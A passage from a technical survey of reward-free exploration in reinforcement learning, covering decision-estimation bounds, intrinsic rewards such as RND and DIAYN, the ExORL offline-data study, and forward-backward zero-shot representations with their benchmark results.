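where the sum runs over the policies found so far. This closely resembles the falling rewards 1/(c + n) of Ridel and Cohen, with expected visits measured relative to μ. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard methods apply. For unknown environments, Amortila and colleagues give algorithms that are both statistically and computationally efficient when coverability is low, with ordinary policy optimisation as a subroutine.

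Low coverability is sufficient for efficient exploration but not necessary. At a fixed starting state, the robot can take any of the A actions with certainty, so C is at least A. The control panel with d sliders has infinitely many settings, so its coverability is infinite, but linear methods can still explore it with a polynomial number of episodes. Restricting the policies can help, because C never exceeds the number of policies under consideration. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* extends this approach by looking for conditions on the policy class that make learning possible in any MDP.

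### The reward-free decision-estimation coefficient

Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, propose a measure that provides both upper and lower bounds. The learner has a set 𝒫 of possible transition models, one of which is correct, and a current set of beliefs about them. The coefficient is the value of a game with four moves:

1. The learner chooses a mix of exploration policies.
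2. An adversary chooses the reward.
3. The learner chooses a mix of policies to return.
4. The adversary chooses the true model P from 𝒫.

The learner's penalty is

(expected loss of the returned policies) − γ · (expected information from exploration).

The information term is the squared Hellinger distance between the distribution of trajectories that P produces under the exploration policies and the distribution the learner expects. This distance measures how easily data can distinguish the two. The adversary can therefore cause a large loss only by choosing a model that exploration would soon reveal. The order of the moves matters because the learner must commit to its exploration before it sees the reward.

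The corresponding algorithm, Reward-Free E2D, solves this game before every episode, runs one of the chosen exploration policies, and shifts its beliefs towards the models that predicted the outcome best. After T episodes, its loss is at most

coefficient + 3γ · log(|𝒫|/δ)/T

for every reward. If the coefficient is at most D/γ for some number D, the best choice of γ gives a loss of at most ε after 12D · log(|𝒫|/δ)/ε² episodes. The lower bound uses the same coefficient, restricted to models close to a reference model. It does not contain log|𝒫|, so the two bounds agree only approximately.

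Reward-Free E2D's generality makes its bound worse in simple environments. In the tabular case, the bound is S³A²H⁵/ε² on the usual scale, compared with the minimum of S²AH³/ε². For the office robot at ε = 1/2, this is 5.5 trillion episodes instead of 115 million. But in low-rank MDPs, its bound is the smallest of the three in the table. The table's episode counts are for d = H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, on the usual reward scale. They omit constants and logarithms, including logarithms of the number of candidates.

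| Result for low-rank MDPs | Bound | Episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFOLIVE (Chen, Modi and colleagues) | d³AH⁸/ε² | 4 × 10¹³ | No efficient method known |
| RAFFLE (Cheng and colleagues) | d²AH⁵(d² + A)/ε² | 4 × 10¹¹ | Feasible with model-fitting and planning subroutines |
| Reward-Free E2D (Chen, Mei and Bai) | dAH⁴/ε² | 4 × 10⁷ | No efficient method known |
| Lower bound (Cheng and colleagues) | dAH³/ε² | 4 × 10⁶ | – |

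RFOLIVE's bound also has a term for the complexity of the reward class, which the table omits. However, RFOLIVE needs only the candidate features Φ, while RAFFLE and Reward-Free E2D also need the candidate measures Ψ.

Reward-Free E2D is within a factor of H of the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. But it has to solve a game over all policies, rewards and models before each episode, and Chen, Mei and Bai leave its computational efficiency to future work. RAFFLE replaces the game with model fitting and ordinary planning, but its bound is about 10,000 times larger in this example.

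## Exploration without rewards in deep reinforcement learning

When states are camera images, nearly every visit count is 0 or 1, so a bonus such as 1/√n is about as large for a robot in a familiar lobby as in a newly discovered room. Neural networks can detect similarities between images, so researchers use them to build substitutes for counts. These substitutes rarely come with guarantees, and most of the evidence for them is experimental.

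### Substitutes for visit counts

Deep learning researchers call an artificial reward for exploration an intrinsic reward. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) compares eight methods that use intrinsic rewards and sorts them into three groups by whether they reward a model's errors, coverage of the state space, or a varied set of skills.

In the first group, the simplest method trains a network to predict the next state and rewards the robot in proportion to the prediction error. This works well if the environment is predictable. But if a door opens at random half the time, even a perfect model can only predict a 0.5 probability that it opens, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however often the robot tries the door.

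Rewarding disagreement among models avoids this problem. Suppose five models each learn from their own resampling of the data, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. After n attempts at the door, their estimates vary around 0.5 with a variance of about 0.25/n, which is 0.0025 after 100 attempts. This reward shrinks at the same rate as the bonus of RF-Express. Random network distillation (RND) passes each state through a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output. The reward is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar states. A randomly opening door soon stops producing reward because both outcomes become familiar, but a screen that shows a new random picture every second keeps producing it.

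Methods in the second group estimate entropy from distances. If the k-th nearest stored state is at distance r in a D-dimensional space, the density of the data there is roughly proportional to 1/r^D, so log r is about −log(density)/D plus a constant. Rewarding log r therefore approximates the −log d reward of maximum-entropy exploration. Maximum-entropy exploration can still neglect rooms that are hard to reach.

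DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") belongs to the third group. It draws a random skill label for each run and rewards the robot when a second network can predict the label from the states the robot visits. With 16 skills, the office robot could make every prediction correct by going to a different room for each skill, but then the other 14 rooms would never appear in the data.

### When the reward favours noise

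*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) examines what an agent would do if it maximised intrinsic rewards perfectly. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display stays off. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and random colours, following a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

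Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that has inspected can use the known rule to simulate the display, so its records can replace those of an agent that chose play. An agent that chose play cannot recover the result of inspection, because no finite period of silence distinguishes an alarm that will ring later from one that never will. Any procedure for reconstructing that result has an error of at least 1/2 in some possible world.

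Several intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour play. The count-based reward in the example is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen the same observation. With the display off, almost every observation is the same, and the agent earns about 63 over 1,000 steps. An agent in play mode that keeps pressing one button sees three common observations and earns about 104. Viteri and colleagues prove that for every horizon of at least 64 steps, all policies that maximise this reward skip inspection.

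Rewarding surprise also leads the agent to choose play. The first observation carries two bits on average in either mode. In inspection, one of these bits is the answer about the alarm, while in play both are noise. But in play the display then produces another random bit at every second step, and the reward counts that bit as much as an informative one. Empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence a future observation, favours play too, because the buttons affect the display only when it is on.

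Viteri and colleagues use a three-state environment for state entropy, where every policy that maximises it picks a random state that reveals nothing and stays there. For DIAYN, they use a five-state environment, where the best DIAYN policies look at the informative state at most half the time.

Rewards based on changes in the agent's beliefs do better. If there are finitely many possible worlds, each with positive prior probability, the undiscounted total information gain always increases when exploration improves. Some other rules that score each change of belief separately can reward learning a little in several stages more than learning everything at once.

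These results concern perfect maximisers in a single run with an irreversible choice. RF-Express would avoid this trap in a small environment that restarts after every episode, because the bonus for play falls with each visit until inspection becomes more attractive. The experiments with neural networks also restart their environments, so the alarm example shows a flaw in the rewards but not how often it will matter.

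### ExORL: collect, relabel, learn

Yarats and colleagues tested whether data collected without rewards is useful for later tasks. They describe their framework, ExORL, as an empirical evaluation of ways to scale up the algorithms of Jin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues with neural networks. It has three steps:

1. An exploration method interacts with a simulated environment and stores its transitions.
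2. For each task, a program computes the reward of every stored transition. This is called relabelling.
3. An offline algorithm learns a policy from the relabelled data alone.

The environments come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. They include Walker (a two-legged robot), Cheetah (a running robot), Jaco (a robot arm) and Cartpole (a pole balanced on a cart). Yarats and colleagues collected data with the eight exploration methods and with random actions. Each dataset normally contained one million transitions from 1,000 episodes.

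The study compared five learning algorithms. Behaviour cloning imitates the data. CQL, CRR and TD3+BC each have a mechanism to avoid overrating actions that are rare in the data, such as CQL's pessimism. TD3 was designed for learning with continued interaction and has no such mechanism. Plain TD3 usually beat the other four on the exploratory datasets.

TD3's success fits the theory, in which pessimism matters mainly when the data have gaps. When the data came from an agent trained for one task, and so had narrow coverage, TD3+BC performed best on that task.

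Yarats and colleagues trained TD3 on two Walker datasets, one from an agent that had learned to stand and one from an agent that had explored without a reward. Averaged over the tasks Stand, Walk, Run and Flip, TD3 scored 106% higher with the exploratory data. One exploratory dataset was enough to nearly solve Stand and Walk, although Run remained further from the optimum. They conclude that generating data is as important for offline learning as improving algorithms.

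In a dataset of one million transitions, a mix with 25% exploratory data gave TD3 nearly the same score on new tasks as 100% exploratory data. All exploration methods improved as the budget grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, though on Walker Run the gains began to level off before the score reached the optimum. DIAYN's data were best at small budgets, and data from ICM, a prediction-error method, were best at large ones.

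Exploration failed in two cases. On Jaco, random actions produced better data than any intrinsic reward, because the exploring agents moved the arm to positions outside its workspace, where the tasks offered little reward. Exploring everywhere leaves fewer samples from the states that matter for a particular task. On Cheetah Run, no dataset led to a near-optimal policy, probably because the agents had explored too little of the high-reward region.

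One thousand episodes is far below the 115 million that the theory gives for an office with 30 rooms. But the theoretical figure covers the worst case for every reward, while ExORL measures average scores on a few tasks. These tasks also existed before anyone collected the data, so the experiment corresponds to the finite-list guarantee.

### Forward-backward representations

ExORL trains a new policy for each task, with 500,000 network updates. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) aim for a zero-shot agent, which should solve any task in the environment after a reward-free learning phase, with no further planning or learning. Their method, forward-backward (FB) representations, builds on the separation of occupancies and rewards.

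Instead of a fixed horizon, it uses a discount factor γ, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its value. Let M(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The value of the action for a reward r is

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′),

summed over all s′. This is the occupancy formula again, but starting from any state and action. FB learns two networks, F and B, that each return d numbers, and approximates M for a whole family of policies:

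M(s, a, s′) ≈ ⟨F(s, a, z), B(s′)⟩ · ρ(s′).

Here ρ is the distribution of states in the dataset, and z is a list of d numbers that identifies the policy. Inserting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ ⟨F(s, a, z), z_r⟩, where z_r = Σ ρ(s′) · B(s′) · r(s′).

The agent can therefore summarise a new reward r as z_r, the average of B · r over stored states. During training, policy z learns to choose the action with the highest ⟨F(s, a, z), z⟩. Setting z = z_r gives a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values for r, so it is optimal if the approximation is exact.

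In practice the representation is not exact. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers in z as there are state–action pairs, which is 120 for the office and infinite for continuous states. Suppose the office robot uses 50 numbers. An errand consists of 120 rewards, one for each pair, so there are at least 70 independent ways to change the errand without changing z_r. The robot would behave the same way for all the resulting errands. Adding a large multiple of such a change can make the error arbitrarily large, because the true values change while the predicted ones stay the same.

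Training may also fail to converge, because the policies depend on F and F has to predict the future visits of those same policies. Standard proofs of convergence rely on each update bringing any two estimates closer together, and Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach show that FB's update does not have this property. It is unknown whether FB converges. In a test with three states and three actions, its predictions of future visits were still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps.

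Their alternative, one-step FB, removes the circularity by predicting only the visits of the policy that collected the data. In the same test, its errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. They also compared the two methods in ten benchmark domains, including four from ExORL. One-step FB scored higher in eight, including Quadruped, a four-legged robot (645 against 246), and Cheetah (378 against 271), but slightly lower on Walker (379 against 400). Averaged over the domains, its score was about 1.4 times as high.

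The drawback of this simplification is that the method improves on the data-collecting policy only once. Suppose a left turn always earns 0.3, while a right turn leads to four doors, one of which earns 1 and the others nothing. If the data come from random actions, the right turn earns 0.25 on average, so the robot turns left and misses the door that earns 1.

### Agents that collect their own data

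FB normally learns from a dataset that another method collected. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Dual-Value Forward-Backward Representation*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) instead let the FB agent explore for itself by following randomly chosen policies z. On Walker, these policies covered only short distances, so the agent had little data about walking far. It gave higher value estimates to runs that later earned low rewards on the Walk task than to runs that earned high ones. FB trained on data from an RND agent did not have this problem.

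The DVFB method adds a second value function. The first is the usual FB value ⟨F, z⟩, and the second predicts future intrinsic reward, which combines RND with a term that keeps the policies distinguishable. The agent chooses actions with a large weighted sum of the two values. DVFB keeps the values separate because FB's training equation fixes the reward for each z, and adding an exploration bonus to that reward would contradict the equation.

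Sun and colleagues trained each agent for two million steps. The table gives scores averaged over four tasks per domain, with a maximum of 1,000 per task. APS, Proto and RND are exploration methods. The scores for FB on these methods' datasets come from Touati and colleagues.

| Domain | FB, own data | FB, APS data | FB, Proto data | FB, RND data | DVFB, own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 114 | 600 | 666 | 654 | 686 |
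| Quadruped | 638 | 690 | 222 | 606 | 715 |
| Cheetah | – | 585 | 583 | 513 | 619 |
| Hopper | 3 | – | – | – | 101 |

The three middle columns use the same learning algorithm, so the differences between them show how the dataset limits later policies. No exploration method is best in every environment. Proto's data give the best results of the three on Walker and by far the worst on Quadruped, where even FB's own exploration does better. A related method that learns a low-rank approximation of the transitions scores 420 on Cheetah with Proto's data and 13 with RND's.

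DVFB's largest gains over FB come from better data. With the best of the three datasets in each domain, FB averages 647 over Walker, Quadruped and Cheetah, compared with 673 for DVFB. However, finding the best dataset requires testing policies on the tasks, which a learner without rewards cannot do. DVFB has the highest average in every domain but not the highest score on every task, contrary to the claim that it consistently outperforms the methods that use fixed datasets. On Walker Flip, for example, it scores 515, while FB with RND data reaches 578.

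The test also departs from the two-phase protocol, because each agent interacts with the new task for 10,000 steps before evaluation to determine z. This is only 0.5% of the training steps, but it means some information about the task comes from new data.

In a maze, DVFB averages 932 for reaching the top-left corner, 203 for the top right, 94 for the bottom left and 4 for the bottom right. FB trained on RND data scores zero for both right-hand corners. Both methods fall short of the theoretical guarantees, which require a good policy for every task. Averaging the scores over the four corners would hide the fact that some tasks fail almost completely.

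*Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) trains several copies of F with a shared B, since two separately trained pairs can describe the same visits with different numbers. Every 100 steps, the agent samples many policies z and follows the one whose predicted value differs most between the copies. RF-UCRL also explores where the value of some policy is most uncertain, but it measures uncertainty with a proven upper bound on the error. Differences between the copies give no such bound, because the copies can all make similar wrong predictions.

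In tests on 15 tasks in five domains, with ten random seeds, the method needed fewer samples than FB with randomly chosen policies in every domain, although the difference was small on Cheetah. Random actions did poorly throughout. Choosing a random policy and following it for a while explores much better than choosing a random action at each step, for the same reason that random actions fail in the combination lock.

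### Exploration with hints about the task

Exploration on real robots has the added problem that most possible movements are useless. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, in simulation. BFM-Zero, an earlier system for humanoid robots, used recordings of human movement to guide exploration, but large collections of movement recordings are not available for four-legged robots.

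FB-MEBE estimates how common each speed is in the stored data and favors rare speeds when choosing goals. A stored state at a speed ten times rarer gets 100 times the weight. The robot pursues these goals 80% of the time and follows random policies the rest of the time. A second learned value discourages unnatural movements, because plain FB produced policies that dragged the robot's feet. Without the rare-speed goals, this second value made exploration worse, possibly because standing still counted as natural.

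On 17 tasks that required different velocities, FB-MEBE had the highest average score of the FB variants. All the variants did reasonably well at moderate speeds, but the others did much worse at high speeds, which were rare in their data. On tasks that required the body to tilt, FB-MEBE was better at large angles and worse at small ones, where ordinary exploration already provides plenty of data. This is the same trade-off as on Jaco. The learned policies worked on the physical robot without further training, following joystick commands for speed, tilt and height.

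This exploration is not fully reward-agnostic. For the velocity tasks, the robot looked for rare velocities, and for the tilting tasks, it looked for rare orientations. The designers therefore used what they knew about the later rewards, even though the agent never saw them. They also warn that the policies will perform poorly on tasks far outside the collected data.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, from April 2026, studies a problem in which the agent observes several rewards during training, such as speed and energy use, but learns only later how much the user cares about each. Applying FB directly worked poorly compared with existing multi-objective methods, probably because randomly chosen policies z bear little relation to the rewards that matter, so the agent rarely visits the relevant states.

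The proposed method, MORL-FB, draws random preferences and computes z from the observed rewards. With two objectives, the exact values of z all lie in a plane, regardless of z's dimension, and exploring with only the policies for those values would be too narrow. MORL-FB therefore computes each z from a small random batch of data, which adds some variety through sampling noise. It outperformed leading multi-objective methods on a range of MO-Gymnasium benchmark tasks, especially when training included few different preferences. Because MORL-FB uses rewards to explore, this result supports using FB to share knowledge between tasks, not to explore without rewards.

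### Which parts of the theory carry over

Dynamics and rewards can still be separated when neural networks are used. This separation makes relabelling possible, and FB is an algorithm based on it. Coverage is also still needed, as the Walker and Quadruped scores show. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) reports another effect of poor coverage. When FB evaluates actions that are missing from the data, the errors sometimes distort the learned representation that all later tasks share.

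There is also an error bound for FB, which Sun and colleagues take from Touati and colleagues. For rewards between 0 and 1, the returned policy loses at most

3ε / (1 − γ),

where ε limits the total error in the predicted future visits from any starting state and action. At γ = 0.99, the predicted visits add up to 100 and the loss is at most 300ε. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 out of 100 would require the predictions to be off by no more than 0.017 visits in total. This must hold for every state and action, including those the robot can hardly reach. The tabular analysis, which weights errors by occupancy, is more forgiving.

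The bound does not specify how many episodes of exploration make ε small, and it gives no way to measure ε without knowing the environment. Sun and colleagues present it as theoretical support for DVFB, but their argument assumes without proof that better exploration reduces ε.

RF-UCRL and RF-Express use stopping rules that certify accuracy. The deep learning experiments instead stop after a fixed number of steps, and researchers judge the dataset by scores on tasks they already have. A user with a new task has no such certificate and must test the policy.

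Collecting broad data may be impractical outside simulation. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses RND datasets but warns that running such an algorithm in a real setting may be costly, slow or dangerous. Real datasets are therefore likely to be smaller and less varied than these benchmarks' datasets.
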